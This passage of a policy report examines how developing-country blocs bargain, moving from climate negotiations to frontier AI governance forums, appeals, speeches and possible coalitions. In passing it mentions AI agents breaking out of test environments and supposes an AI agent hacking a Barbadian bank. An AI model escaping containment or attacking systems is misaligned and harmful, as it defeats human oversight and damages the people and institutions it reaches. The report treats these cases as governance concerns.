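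AOSIS members face a single shared danger, but Betzold and colleagues found in 2012 that even they had diverged on newer subjects, while holding together on their original concerns. Payments for protecting forests are the clearest example. Papua New Guinea, a large forested country, led the campaign for them, while low-lying atolls had little to gain. The talks have taken on many more subjects since 1990, and members' interests may differ on each one.

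### Defences

The African Group has the most elaborate protection against outside offers. Its common position is intended partly to discourage outside powers from offering incentives to individual states. Heads of state approve the position, environment ministers oversee it, and regional institutions supply technical advice. A negotiator who receives a private offer can therefore reply that the decision is up to others, as Schelling would recommend.

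Scholars have criticised Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa for sometimes breaking ranks. A mandate from heads of state offers little protection against this when one of those heads of state is making the deal. The group also has no fixed method for choosing its lead negotiators on each subject, who usually nominate themselves. A government could try to cultivate a candidate by paying for training and travel.

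Blocs are harder to divide when aid arrives through a common fund. The United States could withhold $3 million from Bolivia because it controlled its own aid budget. It would have had much more trouble doing so through the UN climate funds, whose reserved shares favour poor countries and islands regardless of what their delegates said in the final session.

Blocs can also try to keep decisions in a forum where a separate deal needs many signatures. Countries that objected to the Copenhagen Accord denied it official standing for a year, but they could not stop governments from adopting much of its content in Cancún.

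Exposing these offers also has some value. Fry's remark about silver made accepting the accord embarrassing, and the cables embarrassed the payers and the recipients. But publicity cannot work until an offer becomes known, and the cables appeared after most governments had joined.

Blocs rarely discipline members formally, since expelling one would make a small bloc smaller and AOSIS has no charter under which to do it. They mostly tolerate open disagreement on subjects where they have no common position and stay united on those where they do. This lets Guyana and the Marshall Islands stay in the same alliance, but it also means that a rich country can nearly always find some vulnerable states that sincerely agree with it.

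## Where are rules for frontier AI being made, and who has a seat?

The climate blocs argued, and sometimes split, inside one process that included nearly every government. Frontier AI has no such process; legislatures, companies and select groups of governments each write some of the rules, and most of them choose who takes part.

| Where rules arise | Who decides | How | Developing countries' part |
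|---|---|---|---|
| US state law | State legislators and governors | Majority vote | None |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and member governments | Vote; the Commission enforces | None |
| Chinese regulation | Cyberspace Administration and ministries | Government order | China only |
| Company safety frameworks | Executives and boards | Internal decision | A few firms in China and the Gulf |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member institutes | Agreement among members | Kenya and Singapore among ten founders |
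| AI summits | Host, then each signatory | Voluntary declaration | Wide, and wider since 2025 |
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU | Consensus | Guests at most |
| OECD | 38 members | Consensus | Four Latin American members |
| US-China channel | Two governments | Bilateral agreement | China only |
| UN Security Council | 15 members | Nine votes and no veto | Seven of the ten elected members in 2026 |
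| UN Global Dialogue | Co-chairs, after hearing all states | Summary without a vote | All |

### Laws

Only governments can fine an AI company for breaking a rule, and few of them regulate frontier models directly. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Foreign governments have no formal say in either law. The federal government opposes such laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

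The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the code of practice on how to comply, but independent experts wrote the text and the Commission approved it.

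In China, the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to protect someone using a Chinese model in Lagos.

Developing countries benefit somewhat from these laws, though they did not help write them. A model tested for the European market is often the same model the company sells in Dhaka, and anyone can read a published framework. They gain much less from incident reporting, because companies report to officials in Sacramento or Brussels who have no general duty to alert governments elsewhere.

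### Companies and the institutes that test their models

Companies write most of the detailed rules, in documents called safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. They included China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but none from Africa or Latin America. A company can change its framework without government approval, although California requires large developers to publish important changes and give reasons.

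Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and develop ways of testing them. In November 2024 the EU and nine countries formed a network: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only one that was not rich. Membership gives a country expertise and early knowledge more than decision-making power. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot approve or stop a model, and an institute usually sees an unreleased model only if the company lets it.

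### Summits and clubs

At the AI summits, the host government draws up the guest list and leads the drafting, and each guest decides whether to sign. At the first summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments and the EU signed a declaration. The African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The declaration singled out risks in cyber security and biotechnology, Computer Weekly reported. Six months later in Seoul, 27 governments and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

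The later summits drew more signatories and focused less on catastrophic risk. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country, and more than 80 governments endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. The French and Indian hosts wanted to discuss investment, development and access, so wider attendance may not have caused this shift. None of these declarations is legally binding.

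The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. At their June 2026 summit in Evian, France, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme would settle terms of access, one of the main subjects of the proposed international rules, in a forum where developing countries have no vote.

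The OECD published its AI principles in 2019, and the EU drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system for its own law. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico belong to the OECD, but no African country does. Non-members can adopt the principles after the members have agreed on them, as Brazil and Egypt have done.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the capabilities of frontier models.

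In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted the members of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Council of Europe negotiations and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 belonged to none of the seven, most of them in the Global South. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to all seven.

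That count is now out of date. The Paris and New Delhi declarations brought in many governments that had signed nothing before, and every state can attend the UN's new Global Dialogue. But some countries have also set up new groups with selected members. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members led by China, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate the AI supply chain.

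Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at the United Nations University, argues that each of these arrangements is legitimate on its own terms, but that none gives outsiders any standing. He thinks states with something to trade can manage, while the rest must wait and may have to give up control over their own compute and standards to get in. Small groups of governments that already agree can, however, move faster than all 193 UN members trying to reach agreement.

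### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI under the current trade arrangements in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who head the two trade delegations, led the discussion during negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry described the talks as part of the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

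During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026". The American announcement used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

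On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. Two days before that meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

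It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no separate session. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, but his foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government had said by then that the leaders' talk counted as the November session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

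The arrangement between Washington and Beijing gives other countries no seat and no right to be told about an incident. It could still make them safer, since the two governments might contain an accident before it spread if one warned the other early. But a developing country whose hospitals or banks relied on the affected model would depend on one of those governments choosing to pass the warning on.

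### The UN track

The UN's AI work starts from the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024. In the compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. The Assembly set up both in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, also by consensus.

Members of the Scientific Panel serve as individuals. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, with no more than two from any one country, and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority when governments do not agree. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies.

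The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the only AI forum in which every government can take part on formally equal terms. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Companies, academics and campaigners attended too. The president of the UN General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador.

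The Dialogue's mandate allows governments to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned on themes including safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight, open models and how different countries' rules can work together. It excludes military AI, and the Dialogue has no power to adopt rules, test models or settle disputes. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements in Geneva offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace and security.

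On 8 September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary of areas of broad agreement and remaining gaps. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles out the protection of children as a recurring theme. Joris de Mooij, who wrote it, sees a tension in the Dialogue's design, because its breadth makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept.

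The procedure gives developing countries much less to bargain with than a COP does. The co-chairs write the summary on their own responsibility, so a bloc cannot win a concession by refusing to join a consensus on it, and no government has to follow it. The second Dialogue may offer more to bargain with, because its co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, and governments can withhold their agreement on the wording.

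A right to attend is also of little use to a government that cannot prepare. Schoemaker wants funding for delegations that lack technical experts, ministries that cannot form a position, and governments that cannot afford to send anyone. Small islands had the same problems in the early climate talks and partly solved them by pooling delegates.

### The Security Council and the autumn's appeals

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Either of the two leading AI powers can therefore block any rule there. Seven of the ten elected members in 2026 are developing countries, including three least developed countries (the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Somalia).

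France used its turn as Council president to call the meeting of 23 September, which its foreign minister chaired. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios replied for the United States with his warning about a drift toward global governance. The meeting was a briefing rather than a negotiation over a resolution. At Shenzhen two months later, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

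Other governments had already begun looking for partners without Washington. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's abilities cross agreed thresholds.

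The appeal's 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Most signatories were European. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were the only G77 members to sign, so fewer than one in 25 G77 members backed the text at its launch. Kazakhstan and Türkiye, which are not in the G77, also signed. No least developed country did, and Singapore was the only AOSIS member to sign.

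These figures cover only the launch, and the appeal remains open to other leaders. They do not show that the absent governments disagreed, because some may never have received an early draft. Still, the text includes two things that poor countries might want, access to trusted evaluation in every region and a warning against widening the gap in AI's benefits. Ruto of Kenya and Ramaphosa of South Africa signed as individual leaders, not on behalf of the African Group or any other bloc.

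A smaller group went further in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society groups also signed. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and to building a public store of testing tools.

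Those tools could help a country that has no safety institute, and the signatories say they want methods and results to be more accessible across regions. But companies outnumbered governments in the group, and none of the companies came from a developing country. Kenya and South Africa, which signed the September appeal, were not on the Paris list, though that list also remains open. The designers of the common tests will decide which dangers and languages the tests cover.

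AI workers and executives have addressed their appeals mainly to Washington. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

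Clarke calls that request vague, and its signatories named no treaty, forum or date. They acknowledged that pacing has to be international, but they asked one government to act and did not say whether countries that build no frontier models would help decide how fast others may develop them.

### The 2027 calendar

| Date | Event | Who shapes the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A new UN Secretary-General takes office; New York's RAISE Act takes effect | The Secretary-General; New York State |
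| 3–4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Two new co-chairs, consulting all members |
| June | AI summit, Geneva | Switzerland as host, and whoever signs |
| From September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Co-facilitators whom the General Assembly's president appoints |

The Compact's review could be important. The Assembly plans a high-level meeting on it during the session that opens in September 2027, and the results of the Dialogue are meant to inform the review. According to Schoemaker, a wide review would let every government assess the summits, the clubs and the company codes against one set of expectations. A narrow one would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs.

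He warns that officials may settle the scope before the new Secretary-General arrives, through a procedural decision that few people are watching. A bloc that waits for the speeches in September 2027 could find that the subjects it cares about are no longer on the agenda. The May Dialogue in New York and the June summit in Geneva both come earlier. The Dialogue has to admit every country, but the summit's host can choose whom to invite.

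## What do developing countries want from AI rules, and how far do they agree?

On 13 January, six months before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva, the G77 and China told the Dialogue's co-chairs what developing countries wanted from it. Their *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) is the closest thing developing countries have to a joint position on AI.

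Most of the group's requests concern access. It asked for adequate financing, training and technology transfer, chiefly from developed to developing countries, and for rules that would let poorer countries build and expand their own AI capabilities. It named weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills as the basic obstacles, especially for the least developed countries. It also wanted the Dialogue to remain primarily a meeting of governments, with its format, location and participation decided on that basis.

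The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The group came closest to these subjects when it hoped that the Dialogue would help governments understand how to make AI reliable, explainable and responsible. It did not ask for testing before release, incident reporting or limits on what developers may build.

This omission is weaker evidence than it looks. At the time, diplomats were still discussing how to organise the Dialogue, and OpenAI's agents had not yet broken out of their test environments. The text was also issued on behalf of more than 130 governments, including China, which builds frontier models itself, and it left out anything that any of them insisted on deleting.

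In March the Dialogue's co-chairs asked contributors to choose up to four priorities from a list of seven. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, chose capacity-building, AI's wider social and economic effects, human rights, and open-source software and models. Its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) explains these choices. The South Centre did not choose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the first item on the list, but its paper asks for common baselines on safety and trust. The paper also asks for the Dialogue to hear from critics of AI, and for countries whose data trained AI models to share in the gains.

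### The September speeches

By September, governments were more specific. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Two of them, Japan and South Korea, are rich. The two journalists chose which governments to include, so the other nine are better evidence of the range of views than of how many governments hold each one.

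The countries disagreed least about access to AI. Tarique Rahman, prime minister of Bangladesh, said he did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, had made almost the same comparison a day earlier. She backed a proposed fund for AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said he wants African countries to process their minerals themselves.

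India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them in line with its own goals. India is large enough to use that right, but Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo have little prospect of training a frontier model, so for them access mostly means affordable use of models built elsewhere. One joint statement can cover both aims, but these countries would bargain differently. India has reason to resist a rule on who may train large models, while a country that only buys AI would lose nothing directly from one.

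Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have the chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect them all. Lamola asked for the same on Africa's behalf. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, which is outside the G77, went further and called for a UN convention on AI. The UN's planned risk management framework is much weaker. Its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

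António Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That figure seems too high. Nearly 170 states attended, so fewer than 60 would have had any earlier experience, but more than 80 governments had endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration five months before the Dialogue. He may have been counting only older initiatives.

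### Protection from harm

Mottley made the most concrete demands at the Bridgetown summit in November. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of sale.

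In September, President Javier Milei of Argentina had promised almost the opposite: limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, tax incentives, and a commitment not to regulate in advance. Barbados's approach would make the developer cover the hacked bank's losses, while limited liability might leave the bank and its customers to bear much of them. The two approaches also compete, since a company can base itself where the rules are lighter.

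Other kinds of protection are less controversial because they mainly require outside help. Gill cited the World Bank's finding that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The UN's Scientific Panel reported in November that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore be unsafe for a patient in Haiti. Mottley used such gaps to connect safety with access, arguing that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit.

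### Slowing the frontier

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, gave the Security Council the most developed position from the global South on pacing AI development. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he said that humans must keep control of the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. But he also said that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", and warned that a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back.

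Whether limits on AI development would keep developing countries behind depends on the method. If governments capped the largest training runs, the leading developers would have to wait while everyone behind them kept building, and the gap would narrow. If governments instead restricted chip sales, or licensed only the existing developers, the countries behind would stay behind. Dar objected to restrictions on those countries, so he could consistently support a cap on the leaders. Pakistan is also a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is led by China, and China has its own reasons to complain about American restrictions on technology.

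Nigeria was far more sceptical. In a speech that Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered for President Bola Tinubu, the government refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". It compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people and nations. Three years earlier, Nigeria had signed the Bletchley declaration, which singled out catastrophic risks.

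*Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) also shows how differently one government can treat climate and AI. On climate, Nigeria repeated the African Group's complaint that Africa emits little but suffers heavy harm, and asked for finance on grounds of equity. On AI, it made no claim about responsibility for harm and invited the world to work with its young people. Nigeria evidently regards climate change as damage that others have caused, and AI as an industry it wants to join.

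Some developing countries support firmer rules, including Kenya and South Africa, whose presidents signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. By 20 November, 32 states supported the appeal. Even if all twelve that joined after its launch belonged to the G77, only about one in eight G77 members would have signed.

| Kind of demand | Demand | Who has made it | How far developing countries agree |
|---|---|---|---|
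| Access | Money, skills and technology transfer | G77 and China, Bangladesh, DR Congo | Very widely |
| Access | Freedom to build national models | India, and the G77 and China in general terms | In principle, but few could build frontier models |
| Access | Open models | South Centre | Widely popular, but hard to combine with limits on dangerous capabilities |
| Voice | A say for every state | G77 and China, Barbados, Pakistan, South Africa | Widely |
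| Voice | A UN convention | Türkiye | Other governments asked for a say without naming a treaty |
| Protection | Local testing and incident response | Participants at Bridgetown | Little open disagreement |
| Protection | Developers pay for damage | Barbados | Argentina offers companies limited liability |
| Restraint | Mandatory testing before release | Kenya, South Africa | Most G77 members had not signed the appeal |
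| Restraint | Pacing | Pakistan, with conditions | Nigeria and Argentina oppose a cautious approach |

### Two studies of positions

Besides short speeches, governments set out their views in strategies and joint declarations. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, studied 327 official documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20. They used a language model to sort passages by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They also mapped the connections between themes.

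They found that all four organisations prioritised the same ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work, climate and environmental policy, and AI strategy. The organisations often pursued the same goal in different ways, which the researchers call "functional equivalence". To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union is committed to datasets that represent African cultures.

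The study is good evidence that these governments worry about similar subjects, but much weaker evidence that they make the same demands. Nearly any government would list education or the digital economy as a priority. The African Union wants national control over data, whereas APEC wants data to flow freely across borders. Turobov and colleagues reasonably treat both as sensible responses to different economies, but negotiators would struggle to write both into one rule. The United States and China belong to APEC and the G20, so 143 of the 327 documents record positions that the two AI powers helped to shape. Frontier safety is not among the ten themes, and the documents predate the events that put it on the UN's agenda.

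Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, looked for differences instead in *The Differentiated Global South*. They rated countries' AI capability as weak, medium or medium-high, using measures of infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. They judged each country's priorities from its AI strategy, draft laws, budgets and international partnerships. They then sorted countries by capability and priorities into four main types. The last column below shows which of their example countries signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal at its launch.

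| Type | Capability | Main aim | Examples | Signed the appeal at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Weak to medium | Better farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Kenya |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible regional guidelines | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Singapore |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Their own infrastructure and rules | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia | UAE |
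| External-embedding | Weak | Outside support and ready-made rules | Pacific and Caribbean island states | None |

In three of the four types, exactly one of the named countries signed. A country's type therefore predicts little about whether it supports mandatory testing of frontier models, although it may predict fairly well what kind of access it wants. Cai and Guan define a safety orientation largely as borrowing European rules on risk, rights and data, so their scheme has no category for a government that wants leading developers to slow down. Barbados also fits the scheme badly, because the scheme implies that a Caribbean state will depend on rules written elsewhere, but Barbados hosted a summit and demanded terms from the companies.

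Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a unified "third pole" soon. The stronger countries care more about competitiveness and influence over standards, and the weaker ones about infrastructure and funding. They expect looser cooperation on affordable compute, open models, local-language data and AI for public services. Frontier safety is again missing from the list. Cai and Guan praise China's own governance initiative as pioneering, so their preference for building capability over restricting it calls for some caution. Their finding that the countries differ is much easier to check, and the September speeches support it.

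### What southern campaigners asked for

On 3 July, three days before the Geneva Dialogue, two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published their own demands. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, they urged governments to end "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of the South's labour, minerals, energy and data for an industry that others control. They also called for action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, and public investment in global compute.

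Their fifth demand was that governments apply a principle from the climate talks, common but differentiated responsibilities, to AI. This would presumably give the heaviest duties to the countries that lead the industry. The G77 and China had asked only for help to flow mainly from developed to developing countries. The networks blamed both Chinese and American corporations, which they said together control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The G77 negotiates alongside China, so it would find that hard to endorse.

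The networks can speak for their member organisations, and they raise the interests of data workers and mining communities, whom governments often neglect. But they have no mandate from voters and can't speak for southern businesses that want foreign investment or depend on American and Chinese models. Their view that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy is far from Nigeria's optimism, and further still from the approach behind Milei's tax incentives. Pacing was not among their five demands either.

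### Is there a common position on frontier safety?

Developing countries agree in general terms that they need money, skills and technology, and that they should help write the rules. They have not agreed on which of them should get the money first or whether the rules should be binding.

Developing countries have no comparable shared position on restraining frontier development. Few have signed the appeals on frontier AI, and the governments that directly addressed caution in September disagreed about it. Many others have said little, perhaps because they have no experts on the subject, so this should not count as opposition.

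The Bridgetown summit came closest to joining the two agendas. Besides proposing shared pools of chips, participants called for more investment in the Global South and support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua. But the participants included companies, academics and campaigners, and the organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the call does not commit any government.

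A bloc would probably find it easiest to agree on protections such as independent testing in local languages, quick warning of incidents and the right to switch off a supplier's model. These would help countries that use AI and would not hold back those that hope to build it. Dar's objection would not apply to them, and Nigeria could accept them without giving up its optimism. Liability would be harder to agree on because of Argentina.

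Open models could divide even countries that agree on access. The South Centre favours them because countries can adapt them to local needs and depend less on foreign companies. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall the copies. A ban on releasing models with dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would also take away some of the access that developing countries have asked for.

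## Which groupings could bargain for developing countries on AI?

If Barbados alone demanded a kill switch, an AI company could refuse and lose only a very small market. The same demand from a hundred governments would be much harder to refuse. Several existing groups could try to organise this. How useful each would be depends largely on its size, its members' shared interest in AI, its independence from funders that expect something in return, its technical staff, and whether it has a forum where it can draft rules or withhold consent.

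| Grouping | Members | Shared interest in AI | Independence | Technical staff | Where it can draft or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | More than 130 | Access and a say in the rules | Includes a frontier AI power | Small office | UN General Assembly, Global Dialogue |
| African Union | 55 | Skills, data, African languages | Outside partners pay for most programmes | Commission in Addis Ababa | G20 seat; the African Group at the UN |
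| ASEAN | 11 | Digital trade | Members lean towards different powers | Secretariat in Jakarta, Singapore's safety institute | Its own regional agreements |
| BRICS | 11, counting Saudi Arabia | Less American dominance | Includes China and Russia | No permanent office | Its own declarations |
| LDC Group | 43 | Cheap access, training | Relies on donors for advice | Almost none | UN, mainly through the G77 |
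| AOSIS | 39 | Protection for small buyers | Several donors | Almost none | UN, mainly through the G77 |
| Climate Vulnerable Forum | About 70 | None agreed | Several donors | Office in Accra, mostly for finance | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 | Access | China founded and hosts it | Secretariat still forming | Its own Council |

### The broad and regional groups

The G77 and China is the obvious candidate. It has enough members to win votes in the General Assembly, already has a joint statement on AI, and can take part as a group in the Global Dialogue. But it would struggle to press for rules that bind Chinese developers as well as American ones. China shares the other members' complaints about restrictions on technology, so the group can probably ask for access to technology more easily than for outside inspection of AI companies.

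The African Union has a more detailed position. Its ministers approved a continental AI strategy in July 2024, with an emphasis on skills, infrastructure and data. It has also had its own seat at the G20 since 2023, which no climate bloc has. However, it is slow. Its 2014 convention on cyber security and data protection did not take effect until 2023 because too few members had ratified it. The Union depends on outsiders for infrastructure as well as money. China built its headquarters in Addis Ababa, and in 2018 *Le Monde* reported that the building's computers had been sending data to Shanghai every night, which Chinese officials denied.

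ASEAN has better technical resources, thanks largely to Singapore. In 2024 it published a voluntary guide to AI governance for companies. Its members decide by consensus and seldom criticise one another, so the group is good at making its members' rules compatible but much worse at confronting a large power.

BRICS began as a club of large emerging economies. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders issued a statement on AI governance that backed a central role for the UN. BRICS has more technical talent and money than any other group in the table except the G77, which includes most BRICS members. But China and India compete for leadership of the Global South, and a bloc that includes China, Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates has little reason to put the needs of poor countries first.

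### The climate groups

Neither the LDC Group, nor AOSIS, nor the Climate Vulnerable Forum appears to have published a joint position on frontier AI.

Part of the reason is that their mandates are narrow. The least developed countries have separate chairs for climate talks and for general UN business in New York, which in 2024 were Malawi and Nepal respectively. The officials who know how to get a paragraph into a COP decision are mostly climate specialists from environment ministries, while different diplomats handle AI. AOSIS works in New York as well as at the COPs, but its expertise is in climate and the oceans.

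The Climate Vulnerable Forum is freer to take up a new subject because its leaders can issue a declaration on anything. Barbados's presidency gave Mottley a ready channel for her demands on liability and kill switches. The Forum's finance ministers also know the lenders that might pay for data centres. As in the climate talks, though, the Forum could only publish demands, which other groups would have to negotiate.

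For the Forum, a common interest in AI is harder to find than a mandate. Rising seas threaten atolls whatever their politics, but AI affects its members differently. Kenya has a technology industry to promote, while Tuvalu mostly buys foreign services. Protection for small buyers probably comes closest to a common interest, since most members will use models they cannot test.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

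China offers a different kind of grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 along with the other founders. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is based in Shanghai.

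The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 members by 9 November, according to a Chinese foreign ministry count reported in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Most reports give 29, which was correct at first. Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

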